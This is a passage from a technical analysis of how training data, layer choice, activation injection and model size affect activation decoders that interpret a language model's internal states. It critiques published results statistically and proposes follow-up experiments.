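Training on these tasks modestly improved results on some of the held-out classification datasets. On the secret-keeping and other auditing tests, it helped very little and sometimes made results slightly worse. The decoder became much better at describing features, but it didn't surpass GPT-5 mini, which can describe a feature by reading the texts that activate it. Producing the descriptions cost about $1,000, and Karvonen and colleagues left both tasks out of the final mixture.

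The decoder therefore learned the new tasks without becoming much better at anything else. Someone counting only the kinds of task would have expected a broader gain, because the feature questions added a new kind of input and the top-text task a new kind of answer.

### Narrow training on chains of thought

Bauer and colleagues expected to improve their decoders by training them on specialised tasks. They chose a public set of difficult problems about interpreting a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. With narrow training, the decoders quite consistently matched linear probes but never significantly exceeded them.

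A linear probe, about the simplest tool available, multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to decide, for example, whether the answer to a question is yes. A decoder has billions of parameters and can combine the numbers in far more complex ways. If it does no better than the probe, the activations may contain no further information useful for those problems, or the narrow training may have been too limited to teach the decoder to use it. The results do not distinguish between these explanations. In either case, training a decoder on one narrow task takes much more compute than training a probe and gives no clear advantage on that task.

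The order of training tasks also matters. To find out which tasks were useful, Bauer and colleagues trained decoders on them one after another instead of mixing them. The decoders lost much of their ability on any task missing from the current stage, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The team recommends taking at least 10% of the data at every stage from other tasks.

Bauer and colleagues also tried a two-stage schedule. The first stage was 90% context prediction and 10% conversational questions, and the second stage reversed the proportions. They hoped the decoder would learn first to extract information and then to give specific answers, but the schedule produced no meaningful improvement. They still think broad training followed by a shorter specialised stage is worth exploring.

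### What did the useful additions have in common?

None of these experiments isolates what makes a training task useful, so any explanation is conjecture. Context prediction may help because its answers contain so much information. A yes/no answer provides at most one bit, whereas the answer to a context prediction question can be a whole sentence. If these answers average 10.5 tokens, as they would with lengths spread evenly from 1 to 20, the 600,000 examples contain 6.3 million answer tokens, compared with only 336,000 yes/no answers in the classification examples. But long answers can't be enough by themselves, because producing the five top texts for a feature also requires a long answer, and that task brought little benefit.

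The type of input might also matter. Classification and context prediction both use activations from ordinary text, as do the secret-keeping tests and PersonaQA. The sparse autoencoder tasks use one feature at a time, whereas a typical activation contains about 80 active features. A decoder trained on these tasks could learn to name an isolated concept without learning to find the relevant one among 80. This would explain why it improved at describing features but hardly improved at auditing.

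The chain-of-thought tasks may have helped less because they were narrow. Bauer and colleagues say that a good training task should improve performance on many evaluations and be easy to scale. Context prediction uses web pages and conversations about almost any subject, so the decoder has to learn to read many kinds of information. A task about one property of a chain of thought rewards the decoder only for finding that property.

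In the abstract of their ICML paper, Bauer and colleagues also propose that the activations should contain enough information to answer the question, and that the decoder should not be able to answer it through text inversion. Context prediction seems to violate the second principle, since half of its examples ask for the text that came before. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* criticises context prediction on these grounds, arguing that a decoder that has mostly learned to predict nearby tokens can answer questions by paraphrasing the nearby text.

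Yet context prediction brought large gains on Taboo and PersonaQA with Qwen3-8B, even though the input text doesn't contain the answer in either test. The useful half of the task may be predicting later text, which requires the decoder to find signs of what the target model predicts will come next. In Taboo, the target is about to reply and has been trained to give hints about its secret word. In PersonaQA, the target was fine-tuned to follow a person's name with their biography, so its activations at the name may already encode some of the facts. A decoder trained to predict later text could pick up signs of both the secret word and these facts.

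The Haiku result fits this idea, since Haiku's decoder was trained to predict only earlier text and its PersonaQA score didn't rise. But Haiku's training also differed in several other ways, so this is weak evidence. Training two decoders that differ only in whether they predict earlier or later text would be a much better test.

The useful additions were also much larger than the unsuccessful ones relative to the existing training data. Classification and context prediction each more than doubled the training set. The 180,000 feature questions would enlarge a training set of one million examples by only 18%, and the top-text task would add another 18% if it supplied one example per feature. The size of each addition, rather than the quality of the task, might therefore explain why some helped and others had little visible effect.

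## Does variety matter more than volume?

Karvonen and colleagues ran one experiment to separate the benefit of a new kind of task from the benefit of extra examples. They added context prediction to the training data for Qwen3-8B but cut the mixture to 400,000 examples, the same number as in the training set without it. This decoder did better on most of their tests, and one trained on the full million examples did better again. They conclude that variety and volume both help. That is plausible, but finding out which matters more would require a fourth training run.

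### Three decoders for Qwen3-8B

| Training examples | Narrow set | Truncated mixture | Full mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt questions | 64,000 | 25,600 | 64,000 |
| Yes/no classification | 336,000 | 134,400 | 336,000 |
| Context prediction | 0 | 240,000 | 600,000 |
| Total | 400,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Updates at a batch size of 16 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 62,500 |

The breakdown of the truncated mixture assumes that the team cut every type of task by the same proportion, which fits the 60% share they report for context prediction.

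The narrow set and the truncated mixture are the same size, so comparing them shows the effect of changing the kinds of task. The effect of size shows up in the comparison between the truncated and full mixtures, which have the same proportions. The truncated mixture replaces 240,000 labelled examples with context prediction, leaving only 160,000, yet most scores rose. This is useful for a team with a fixed training budget, since context prediction examples take almost no effort to make.

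It's less clear how much the scores rose, because the paper's text ranks the three decoders without giving the distances between them. It also doesn't name the tests on which the truncated mixture failed to win. The paper's other Qwen3-8B results cover Taboo, held-out classification, and PersonaQA in open-ended and yes/no forms. If the same four tests apply here, "most" means three out of four. If the two decoders were equally good and each test were a coin toss, the one trained on the truncated mixture would still win at least three tests 31% of the time. The smallest gain would probably be on held-out classification, because the truncated mixture has 60% fewer yes/no training questions.

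Neither the text nor the figure's caption mentions repeated runs or error bars. On open-ended PersonaQA, an accuracy of 14% on 600 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Two decoders near that accuracy would have to differ by roughly 4 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and random differences between training runs would raise that threshold.

The yes/no form of PersonaQA is harder to interpret. According to *trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles*, the published Activation Oracle gets 60% of these questions right without receiving any activations, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. One decoder could therefore beat another on this metric because of how it tends to answer, even if it doesn't read activations any better.

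The evidence for a real effect is stronger on Taboo and open-ended PersonaQA. Going from the narrow set to the full mixture brought large gains on both tests. Each total is the sum of the gain from changing the tasks and the gain from increasing the size, so at least one of them must be large on each test. But Karvonen and colleagues ran the matched comparison on Qwen3-8B, the model on which adding tasks helped most, and didn't repeat it on Gemma, Llama or Haiku. They acknowledge that the value of extra diversity depends on the model and the test.

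### Equal numbers of examples, unequal amounts of text

Volume can be measured in answer tokens as well as in examples. If context prediction answers average 10.5 tokens, the 240,000 examples in the truncated mixture contain about 2.5 million answer tokens.

In the truncated mixture, other examples replaced 201,600 yes/no questions and 38,400 system prompt questions. For the replaced questions to supply as many answer tokens as those examples, the system prompt answers would have to average about 60 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues give "Formal and professional" as one example answer, which is much shorter. The truncated mixture therefore probably gave the decoder more text to learn from, and some of the apparent benefit of variety could come from volume. Matching the two training sets by answer tokens would give the narrow set more examples and make the comparison stricter.

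The truncated and full mixtures also differ in more than one way. The full mixture has 600,000 context prediction examples instead of 240,000, so it probably covers more subjects and styles. The decoder also trains on it for 2.5 times as many updates. Making two and a half passes through the truncated mixture would show how much of the gain comes from longer training alone.

### The missing fourth run

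| | 400,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Without context prediction | Narrow set | Missing |
| With context prediction | Truncated mixture | Full mixture |

Nobody can tell from the other three runs whether more data would help a narrow mixture as much as it helps a varied one. Suppose the narrow set scored 10% on some test, the truncated mixture 14% and the full mixture 18% (invented numbers). The missing run could then lead to very different conclusions:

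| Invented score of the missing run | Gain from size without context prediction | Gain from context prediction at 1,000,000 examples | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 points | 8 points | Extra examples help only if the mixture includes context prediction |
| 14% | 4 points | 4 points | Each change helps equally with or without the other |
| 18% | 8 points | 0 points | With enough narrow data, context prediction adds nothing |

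With these numbers, the credit each factor receives depends on the order in which the changes are made. The three existing runs would seem to divide it equally, with 4 points for context prediction and 4 for size. If a team had instead enlarged the narrow set first and then added context prediction, all 8 points would go to context prediction in the top row and to size in the bottom row. Karvonen and colleagues accurately say that their experiment "partially disentangles" the two factors.

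Training the missing decoder would take about 10 hours on an H100 and require another 600,000 labelled examples. To keep the narrow set's proportions, each classification dataset would have to supply 120,000 examples instead of 48,000, and LatentQA's 16,732 data points would have to supply 160,000, or nearly ten each. Many of these would differ only in the question or the choice of activations, so the extra examples might improve the decoder less than the original ones.

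### Is the gain due to variety or to context prediction?

Context prediction added new texts and longer answers, and its objective is closer to a language model's original training. Any of these could explain the improvement. The tasks also differ in how they select activations, although Bauer and colleagues changed the selection method in their own recipe and found no significant effect. Because the experiment added only one task, it doesn't show whether the improvement came from having more tasks or from that particular task.

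It isn't even clear that the truncated mixture is more varied than the narrow set. One measure of variety is the probability that two training examples chosen at random belong to the same task:

P = Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of the examples that belong to task i, and a lower P means a more varied training set. The result depends on whether the seven classification datasets count as one task or seven:

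| Way of counting tasks | P for the narrow set | P for the truncated mixture |
|---|---|---|
| All classification as one task | 73% | 48% |
| Each classification dataset as a task | 13% | 38% |

The truncated mixture is more varied than the narrow set if all classification counts as one task, but much less varied if each dataset counts separately. Context prediction makes up 60% of its examples, while the narrow set is spread almost evenly over eight tasks. Two randomly chosen examples therefore share a task 38% of the time in the truncated mixture and 13% of the time in the narrow set. Counting the prediction of earlier and later text as two tasks lowers the 38% to 20%, which is still higher than 13%. By this count, the decoder improved even though its training data became less varied, so the usefulness of context prediction would explain the improvement better than variety.

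Two other results suggest that the choice of task matters. Adding the sparse autoencoder tasks hardly helped on the auditing tests. Bauer and colleagues raised their decoders' scores by replacing one dataset with a better one, without increasing the volume of training data.

A more direct check would be to train a decoder on 400,000 examples of context prediction alone. If it matched the decoder trained on the truncated mixture, the other tasks would have contributed little. If it did worse, that might only be because it had not been trained to answer questions. Including the same small share of question answering in every run would reduce this problem.

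Better text inversion may also explain the gains, and *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the decoders' apparent successes to it. It could raise scores on held-out classification but is much less likely to explain gains on Taboo or PersonaQA, so the scores on individual tasks matter more than the number of wins.

### Why the ranking depends on the amounts

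Even with the missing run, the comparison of variety and volume would hold only for the amounts tested. Suppose that each doubling of the data adds the same number of points to a score. Going from 400,000 examples to 1,000,000 is about 1.3 doublings, while going to 4,000,000 is about 3.3 and would produce a gain 2.5 times as large. The measured benefit of context prediction would probably also change if its share were 10% or 90% instead of 60%. A researcher could therefore make either factor look more important by choosing larger or smaller steps.

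It would be more useful to know how many extra narrow examples would improve the decoder as much as adding context prediction does. If the narrow mixture needed 800,000 examples to match the truncated mixture at 400,000, adding context prediction would help as much as doubling the data. If the narrow mixture's scores levelled off below those of the truncated mixture, no amount of narrow data could replace context prediction. Finding out would require training on the narrow mixture at several sizes.

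In their paper, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that diversity and quantity both "contribute meaningfully" to performance. In a summary on Anthropic's website, they make the stronger claim that developers can improve decoders "simply by scaling training data quantity and diversity", and add that further scaling "could yield predictable improvements".

The matched experiment gives only limited support for that prediction because it has just two sizes with the same proportions, too few to show whether the gains are slowing down. Bauer and colleagues found a very strong scaling law for context prediction, but it describes the training loss, which a decoder may lower just by learning surface statistics of text. The word "simply" is also misleading if the choice of task matters as much as these results suggest.

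### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could settle the matter by crossing several numbers of tasks with several numbers of examples, training decoders for every combination. They would draw the tasks at random from a larger pool and could then fit a formula such as:

S = α + β · log₂N + γ · log₂K + δ · log₂N · log₂K + m

S is the test score, N is the number of examples, K is the number of tasks, and m is the average merit of the tasks drawn. The other four symbols are coefficients to estimate. Doubling the number of examples adds β + δ · log₂K points, and doubling the number of tasks adds γ + δ · log₂N. If δ is zero, the benefit of extra examples doesn't depend on the number of tasks. If δ is positive, doubling either one adds more points when the other is larger, so which doubling helps more can change as the training set grows. The three existing runs are too few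 to estimate four coefficients, even if all tasks have equal merit.

The random draws would help separate the effect of having more tasks from the effect of having useful ones. If researchers always add context prediction last, it appears only in their largest collections, and they can't tell whether those collections did well because they were large or because they included context prediction. With random draws, context prediction would sometimes appear alone or with one other task, and some larger collections would leave it out. Researchers could then average over many draws to see the effect of the number of tasks, and compare collections with and without context prediction to see what it contributes.

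Published work already provides about 15 tasks to draw from: the Activation Oracle's nine, the two sparse autoencoder tasks, three from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, and a set of questions by Bauer and colleagues about what comes later in a model's reasoning. Because seven of these are yes/no classification, each collection drawn from them should balance question formats, so that a larger collection doesn't just contain more questions of the same form.

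One possible grid would use 1, 2, 4 and 8 tasks, each with 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 examples in total. Splitting the examples equally among tasks would give the largest eight-task run 50,000 per task. Training all 16 decoders once would take 3 million examples, or about 30 H100-hours at the training speed for Qwen3-8B. Repeating this for ten random draws would take about 300 hours. Trying three learning rates for every decoder would raise the total to about 900 hours, but would reduce the risk of blaming a lack of variety for poor results caused by a badly chosen learning rate.

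The choice of tests would matter too. Adding training tasks makes it more likely that one of them closely resembles a test. Scores could then rise without the decoder getting better at reading activations in general. Taboo and open-ended PersonaQA would be safer tests than held-out classification, since no training task requires the decoder to name a secret word or an invented fact about a person.

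The researchers should also use the same collection of texts for every task where possible, so that adding a task doesn't bring in new subjects. They could then vary the texts separately. Bauer and colleagues say that a disproportionate share of their reasoning texts were about mathematics, which they think is probably not ideal. They also want to explore using a more diverse collection of texts for context prediction.

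## How much improves without adding any data?

Bauer and colleagues raised the Activation Oracle's score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435 without increasing the amount of training data. They replaced some of the data with better data and changed how the decoder receives activations, and each change accounts for roughly half of the gain. All the decoders in their main comparisons read activations from Qwen3-8B and trained on exactly 50 million tokens, with the same learning rate according to the paper. Most of the scores are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

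The benchmark, AObench, tests whether a decoder can report things like a secret word, the answer a model would give if interrupted, or whether the model is about to change its mind. It also tests whether the decoder's answers are specific and free of invented details. The overall score is adjusted so that guessing gives zero.

| Change | What it alters | Gain in AObench score |
|---|---|---|
| New questions in place of LatentQA | Training data | 0.066 (from 0.244 to 0.310) |
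| Target model's own text in place of web text | Training data | 0.030 (from 0.244 to 0.274) |
| Layer 22 in place of layer 18 | Input | 0.025 |
| Five adjacent layers | Input | 0.05 |
| Stronger injection | Input | About 0.02, on top of the other changes |
| Full recipe | Both | 0.191 (from 0.244 to 0.435) |

### Questions about what the model will do next

The largest gain came from replacing the LatentQA questions. Bauer and colleagues criticize these questions for being about details of a complicated prompt, which are often hard to retrieve from the activations, rather than about the target model's own reasoning. They also consider o1, which wrote the questions, outdated.

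Training on questions that the activations can't answer wastes examples and also teaches the decoder to guess or be vague. The decoder can still lower its loss by giving the most common answer to that sort of question, or one vague enough to be partly right. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found both problems in the published Qwen3 decoders. Their answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and when pushed to be specific, the decoders confidently made things up.

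The new questions come from the target model's chains of thought:

1. The target model works through a problem and writes out its reasoning.
2. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the reasoning and splits it into two parts.
3. Sonnet writes a question about the second part. Its instructions are to choose a question that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but that the activations from the first part could plausibly answer.
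4. The decoder receives activations from the first part and trains to give the correct answer, which is known from the second.

In an invented example, a model calculates that two trains meet at 3.40 and writes "Let me check this". In the second part of the text, the check fails and the model sets up a new equation. Sonnet might generate a question about whether the model will keep its first answer. The answer isn't in the first part, but the model's activations there may already contain signs of doubt.

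Sonnet has to infer what the activations contain from the text alone, so some questions will be unanswerable. A decoder will be able to answer others from the text by reconstructing the calculation and spotting the mistake. The procedure makes both problems less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Bauer and colleagues replaced only LatentQA, keeping the context prediction text and the choice of layer the same, and the score rose from 0.244 to 0.310. They also found that the decoder gave more specific answers and followed instructions better. System prompt questions made up only 6.4% of the original Activation Oracle's training examples. If the new questions had a similar share, replacing this small part of the training set produced more than a quarter of the full recipe's gain.

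It's hard to tell which feature of the new questions helped, because the replacement changed the author, the texts, the subject matter and the way of avoiding text inversion all at once. The new questions also resemble the benchmark more closely than the old ones. Several AObench tests concern a model's reasoning, including whether it is about to backtrack and what it would answer if stopped halfway through. A decoder trained on system prompts has had little practice with such questions, so some of the 0.066 gain may come from a better match between training and test. A benchmark made up mostly of questions about hidden instructions might favour LatentQA.

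### The target model's own text

For their second change to the data, Bauer and colleagues replaced FineWeb, the text used for context prediction, with chains of thought that the target model had written. Researchers call such text on-policy because it comes from the model under study.

When a model reads a web page, the next words depend on what the page's writer wanted to say. A decoder can predict them fairly well from the preceding text, with little information about how the target model interpreted it. When the model is writing, its own activations determine the next words, so a decoder benefits more from learning to detect the model's plans. Text written by the model is also closer to what people would use a decoder to study, such as what an AI agent was doing during a task.

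The argument is plausible, but the on-policy text raised the score only from 0.244 to 0.274, less than half as much as the new questions did. The new questions also use the target model's chains of thought, and Bauer and colleagues warn that training on them may already provide some of what the on-policy text would add.

The totals show no clear sign of this overlap. If the decoder learned the same things from the changes, the full recipe should gain less than the sum of the separate gains. The full recipe gained 0.191, while the separate gains add up to about 0.17 if the 0.05 for five layers is measured from layer 18, or about 0.19 if measured from layer 22. But small errors in the five separate measurements could easily hide an overlap of 0.01 or 0.02.

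Bauer and colleagues still expect the largest future gains to come from a better unsupervised task, one that needs no written questions. Their results don't contradict this, because their experiments changed only the text and kept the task of predicting nearby tokens. The researchers suggest that natural language autoencoders, which learn to describe activations by trying to reconstruct them, could eventually replace context prediction as the first stage of training.

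### Which layers, and how many?

The original Activation Oracle trained on activations from three depths, but each example used only one of them. Bauer and colleagues compared single layers and found that performance peaked at layer 22, about 62% of the way through Qwen3-8B. Layer 22 scored 0.025 higher than layer 18, the halfway point. The layer-22 decoder's model card, *qwen3-8b-ao-v3-abl2b-layer22*, lists no other change from the original settings.

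Supplying activations from layers 21 to 25 together brought a gain of 0.05. If the gain is measured from layer 18, half of it comes from choosing a better layer. The gain was largest on model-diffing tasks, which are about how a fine-tuned model differs from the original. However, five layers need five placeholders per token position, which makes prompts longer and training slower. According to the team, a single layer at about 65% depth provides most of the gain.

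The longer prompts also complicate the comparison at equal volume. If the 50 million tokens include placeholders, the five-layer decoder saw fewer examples than the single-layer one, so the scores understate its advantage per example. If they don't, both decoders saw about the same number of examples, but the five-layer decoder used more computation.

Work on activation decoders had concentrated on the quantity and diversity of training data. Niclas Luick, whom Bauer and colleagues credit with the idea of supplying several layers at once, had earlier argued that missing information from other layers was a separate bottleneck. A model's representation of a text changes from layer to layer, and the information needed to answer a question may be clearest in one layer or spread over several. A decoder that receives only one layer may lack that information, however much training it has had. If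 given several layers, it could attend to the most useful one or combine them.

To test this, Luick trained decoders for two sizes of Qwen3 on activations from three or six layers at once. The training tasks and settings were largely those of Karvonen and colleagues, and the published single-layer decoders served as the baseline. This table gives average accuracy on the seven held-out classification datasets:

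| Model | Layers supplied together | Accuracy | Gain over the single-layer decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 71.6% to 72.2% | 6.6 to 7.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 73.7% to 76.4% | 8.7 to 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 75.6% to 77.5% | 5.8 to 7.7 points |

The ranges cover training sets of different sizes. Luick enlarged the sets by choosing new token positions from the same classification texts. The larger sets typically gave the higher accuracies, but even the smallest, with about 390,000 examples, gave better results than the baseline's million. But each of Luick's examples contains three or six times as many activations as a baseline example, so the decoders had not necessarily seen fewer activations in total.

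These results are good evidence that a decoder's input can limit it as much as the size of its training set, at least on this test. Accuracy on the classification tasks used in training stayed about the same. The results are weaker evidence that a decoder needs to combine layers. The largest gains were in recognising the language of a text and telling singular from plural subjects, where accuracy on the 4-billion-parameter model rose from about 60% to between 80% and 90% when the decoder read six layers. A model may compute such basic properties in its early layers, so a decoder reading a single early layer might do just as well. Luick suggested this comparison but did not run it, and did not examine how the decoders used the extra layers.

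Bauer and colleagues are less positive about multi-layer decoders in the abstract of their ICML paper than in the longer version. In the abstract, they describe these decoders as a preliminary negative result, because the extra layers lowered the training loss without substantially improving performance on other evaluations. The two accounts may differ partly over whether 0.05 is substantial. The choice of tests could also matter, since AObench has no questions about language or grammatical number, where Luick found the largest gains.

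### Stronger injection

The last change makes the inserted activation more prominent. In the original recipe, the code scales the target's activation to the length of the decoder's own activation, h, and adds the two to get h′. If their directions are unrelated, h′ is √2, or about 1.41, times as long as h. The stronger version then stretches the sum to twice the length of h:

h″ = 2|h| · h′ / |h′|

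According to *qwen3-8b-ao-v3-best-steering2p0-seed7*, a model card for one of the finished decoders, this stretching happens when the decoder answers questions, so it requires no extra training.

Bauer and colleagues suggest that stretching works because language models tend to give tokens roughly equal weight and rarely need to base a whole explanation on one of them. A longer activation could help overcome this tendency. But stretching lengthens the decoder's own activation by the same factor, so the balance between the two doesn't change. It more likely works because each later layer adds something to the activation, and these additions change a longer activation proportionally less.

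The stretching had a small effect on the overall score. *qwen3-8b-ao-v3-best-steering2p0*, another of the model cards, reports an average of 0.414 over four runs without it and 0.437 for a single run with it. Because there was only one run with the stretching, chance could account for much of the difference. The gain on hallucination, from 79% to 85%, looks more useful. That score averages four tests, including whether the decoder names the wrong subject and whether it invents details.

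Where the activations go in also matters. Every Qwen3-8B run that replaced the token's initial embedding, as natural language autoencoders do, performed significantly worse than the original formula, although Bauer and colleagues did not test this formally. According to the model cards, the decoder also came to depend, by accident, on the activation from the first available position. Nearly every training example included it, and the decoder gives noticeably stranger answers when a user leaves it out.

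### Better answers from a finished decoder

Sampling several answers can make a decoder more reliable without further training, because agreement among the answers helps a user tell which ones to trust. On the Taboo test, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers for each item and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those answers were correct.

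Further training of finished decoders was less successful. The team tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, but this was unstable and the decoders often collapsed into repeating similar outputs. Reinforcement learning, with a language model grading the answers, improved some evaluations and worsened others. One grading criterion was whether an answer changed when the decoder received activations from a different context. The main obstacle was that the grader could not reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones, even with explicit criteria.

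### Are the gains marginal or substantial?

Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in usability substantial. The AObench score rose by 78%, but it combines tests of what a decoder can extract with tests of how it expresses its answers. The score for specific answers, also adjusted for chance, rose from 0.076 to 0.205. A decoder could achieve some of that gain by committing to specific answers more often, without extracting any more from the activations.

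Hallucinations at first became more common when the team introduced the new questions. They attribute this to the decoder's more specific answers, which contained more claims that could be wrong. With the later changes, the hallucination score improved steadily, from 68.8% to 84.6%. Most of the tests also improved, and no single one accounts for the overall gain.

The measurements are somewhat uncertain. Language models judge the open-ended answers, and Bauer and colleagues warn that these judges are noisy and that several scores depend on how the question is worded. They found the same ranking of recipes across seeds and small variations, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact differences between scores.

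The model card *qwen3-8b-ao-v3-best-steering2p0-seed7* lists a learning rate of 0.00003 for the best recipe, three times the rate in the paper's figures. If the card is right and the baseline used the lower rate, the higher rate could explain part of the full recipe's gain. It would not affect the gain from the new questions alone if both decoders in that comparison used the paper's rate.

### What this means for the data curves

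Each curve of performance against data volume applies to one training recipe. The LatentQA curve, for example, shows the effect of adding more questions of a kind that Bauer and colleagues consider flawed. Its slope may be a poor guide to the effect of adding more of the new questions.

In the scaling law L(N) = E + A · N^(−a), a better recipe could change any of the three constants:

- **A smaller A** would make each example worth more. The old recipe could catch up with enough extra data, and the difference between the two would shrink as both approached the same floor.
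- **A lower floor E** would give a lasting advantage. Supplying more layers could do this if they contain information that a single layer lacks, since no number of single-layer examples would make up for it.
- **A larger exponent a** would make the loss approach its floor faster as data grows, so small experiments could underestimate what the recipe would achieve at a larger scale.

Huang and colleagues delayed a plateau in the quality of their encoder's concepts by reviving the inactive ones. But nobody seems to have measured how a better training recipe affects how much a decoder's answers improve with more data. Bauer and colleagues compared their recipes with only one amount of training data.

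Without such a curve, it's impossible to say how much data the new questions are worth. If each doubling of the original training set added 0.02 to the AObench score, a gain of 0.066 would be worth about ten times as much data, but if each doubling added 0.05, it would be worth only two and a half times as much. Training the old recipe on 25 and 100 million tokens would give a first estimate. Training the new recipe on the same two amounts would show whether its advantage grows or shrinks with more data.

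## How does performance change with the size of the models?

Pan and colleagues trained LatentQA decoders for Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the held-out loss fell as the models grew. The 3-billion-parameter decoder was far better than the 1-billion-parameter one at identifying the persona assigned by a hidden system prompt. But the decoder and its target always grew together, so the gain could come from either. The closest evidence for separating their effects comes from experiments in which one model reads another's activations.

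### The loss curve

The training procedure and the 500 evaluation controls were the same as in the experiment on dataset size. Pan and colleagues take the falling loss as a sign that decoders built on still larger models will perform better.

Some of the fall in loss would happen with any larger language model. The correct answers are full sentences written by o1-preview, such as "The assistant crafts responses that briefly highlight a sense of self-assured victory," and only a few of those words depend on the activations. A larger model is better at predicting the other words from general patterns in English, so its loss falls even if it extracts nothing more from the activations. Measuring each decoder's loss again without activations would show how much of the improvement comes from reading them.

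The choice of layer may also have distorted the curve. Pan and colleagues chose layer 15 for the 8-billion-parameter model, where it is in the middle of 32 layers, and report using it in all their experiments. But layer 15 is at or next to the end of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which has 16 layers, and less than a fifth of the way through the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, reading layer 30 instead of layer 15 raised the loss from 1.013 to 1.067, and reading layer 7 raised it to 1.114. These differences are large, since quadrupling the training data changed the loss by roughly 0.1 at most. If the team read layer 15 at every size, the smallest and largest models were at a disadvantage. The curve would then exaggerate the gain from 1 to 8 billion parameters and understate the gain from 8 to 70 billion.

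### Identifying a hidden persona

Pan and colleagues also tested the three smaller sizes on a practical task. A system prompt tells the target model to pretend to be a famous person or fictional character, and the user then gives it an unrelated instruction, such as to write a sentence containing the word "antidote". The decoder receives activations only from the user's message and answers questions about what the assistant is best known for. GPT-4o then uses the answers to choose a persona from a list of 25.

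The easy list mixes fictional characters, political leaders and scientists, including Mickey Mouse and Cleopatra. The hard list contains only scientists, some of them in the same field, such as the geneticists Gregor Mendel and Barbara McClintock. None of the personas appears in the decoder's training data.

| Size of decoder and target | Easy list | Hard list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 30% | 12% |
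| 3 billion | 96% | 88% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 92% |

The smallest decoder may have learned almost nothing useful for the hard list. Its 12% score is above the 4% expected from one random guess, but the procedure allows up to five attempts. When GPT-4o chooses the wrong persona, the decoder reads another of the five dialogues, and GPT-4o chooses again with the extra answers. If the scores count these later attempts, random guessing could score 20%, because five different guesses would include the right persona that often.

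The change in score from 3 to 8 billion parameters is much smaller, and whether it is statistically significant depends on the number of trials, which Pan and colleagues don't give. If the percentages are exact, they can't have run just one trial for each of the 25 personas, because a score of 30% would mean 7.5 successes. All the scores would fit 50 trials, or two per persona. They would also fit 125 trials, one for each combination of persona and dialogue, if the percentages were rounded.

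For two scores p₁ and p₂, each from n independent trials, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With scores of 0.88 and 0.92 and 50 trials, this is 0.060, or 6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured difference of 4 points:

| Trials per model | Correct at 3 billion | Correct at 8 billion | 95% interval for the gain |
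|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 | 46 | −8 to +16 points |
| 125 | 110 | 115 | −3 to +11 points |

Both intervals include zero, so the 8-billion-parameter decoder may be no better than the 3-billion one on this test. Detecting a true difference of 4 points with 80% reliability would take about 880 trials per model. The easy list can't help detect a difference, because the larger decoder already scores 100% and the smaller one scores 96%, a gap of only two trials in 50.

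The 70-billion-parameter model has no score on this test, and we would learn little from one. Scores are already at 100% on the easy list and could rise by at most 8 points on the hard list. A list of several hundred obscure scientists would leave more room for improvement.

The persona scores therefore show one large improvement, between 1 and 3 billion parameters. They don't show whether the improvement was gradual or whether the decoder became useful at a particular size in between. A decoder for Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, scored 90% and 80% after training on the same dataset. These scores are slightly below those for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, but the differences could be due to chance.

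### Is it the decoder or the target?

Suppose the system prompt says to pretend to be Gregor Mendel. The target must have learned who Mendel was, and it must keep representing the role while it processes an instruction unrelated to genetics. The decoder must then detect Mendel in the activations and have learned enough about him to describe his work. A 1-billion-parameter model could fail at any of these steps.

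A larger decoder may read activations better because it has more knowledge and more layers to process them. Its LoRA adapter is also larger, even at the same rank, because a larger model has more and bigger matrices. At the rank of 32 that Pan and colleagues used, the adapter has about 22 million trainable parameters in the 1-billion-parameter model and about 84 million in the 8-billion-parameter model.

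Alternatively, a larger target's activations may contain more information. Each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter one, and a more capable model has probably inferred more about the text.

The larger target may also be better at staying in character. While building their dataset, Pan and colleagues noticed that models didn't always follow instructions to imagine being someone. They made the instructions more emphatic and had o1-preview write the dialogues, because it followed the instructions better than the target did. The persona test lacks this safeguard. If the 1-billion-parameter target doesn't follow the system prompt, its activations may contain little sign of Mendel, in which case even a perfect decoder would fail. This problem affects the loss curve less, because every target processes the same dialogues by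 o1-preview.

An auditor usually has to examine a particular model and can't replace it with a larger one, so it matters why decoding improves with model size. If larger decoders are better at decoding activations, the auditor could try using a larger decoder on the same model. If instead larger models have activations that are easier to decode, a larger decoder wouldn't help, but decoders should work better on future, larger models without any special effort.

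Two sets of training runs would help to separate these explanations. In one, decoders with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters would read the 8-billion-parameter target, so that only the decoder changed. In the other, an 8-billion-parameter decoder would read targets of all four sizes. As a simpler check on role-playing alone, researchers could score the decoders only on dialogues in which the target's reply showed that it had adopted the persona.

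A decoder that starts as a copy of its target already represents ideas in the same way. In a mixed pair, the decoder is a different model that represents the same idea with different numbers, and often with more or fewer of them, so the target's activations have to be translated for it. A larger decoder could therefore do worse because the translation was poor, even if it was better at interpreting activations.

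### A larger model reading a smaller one

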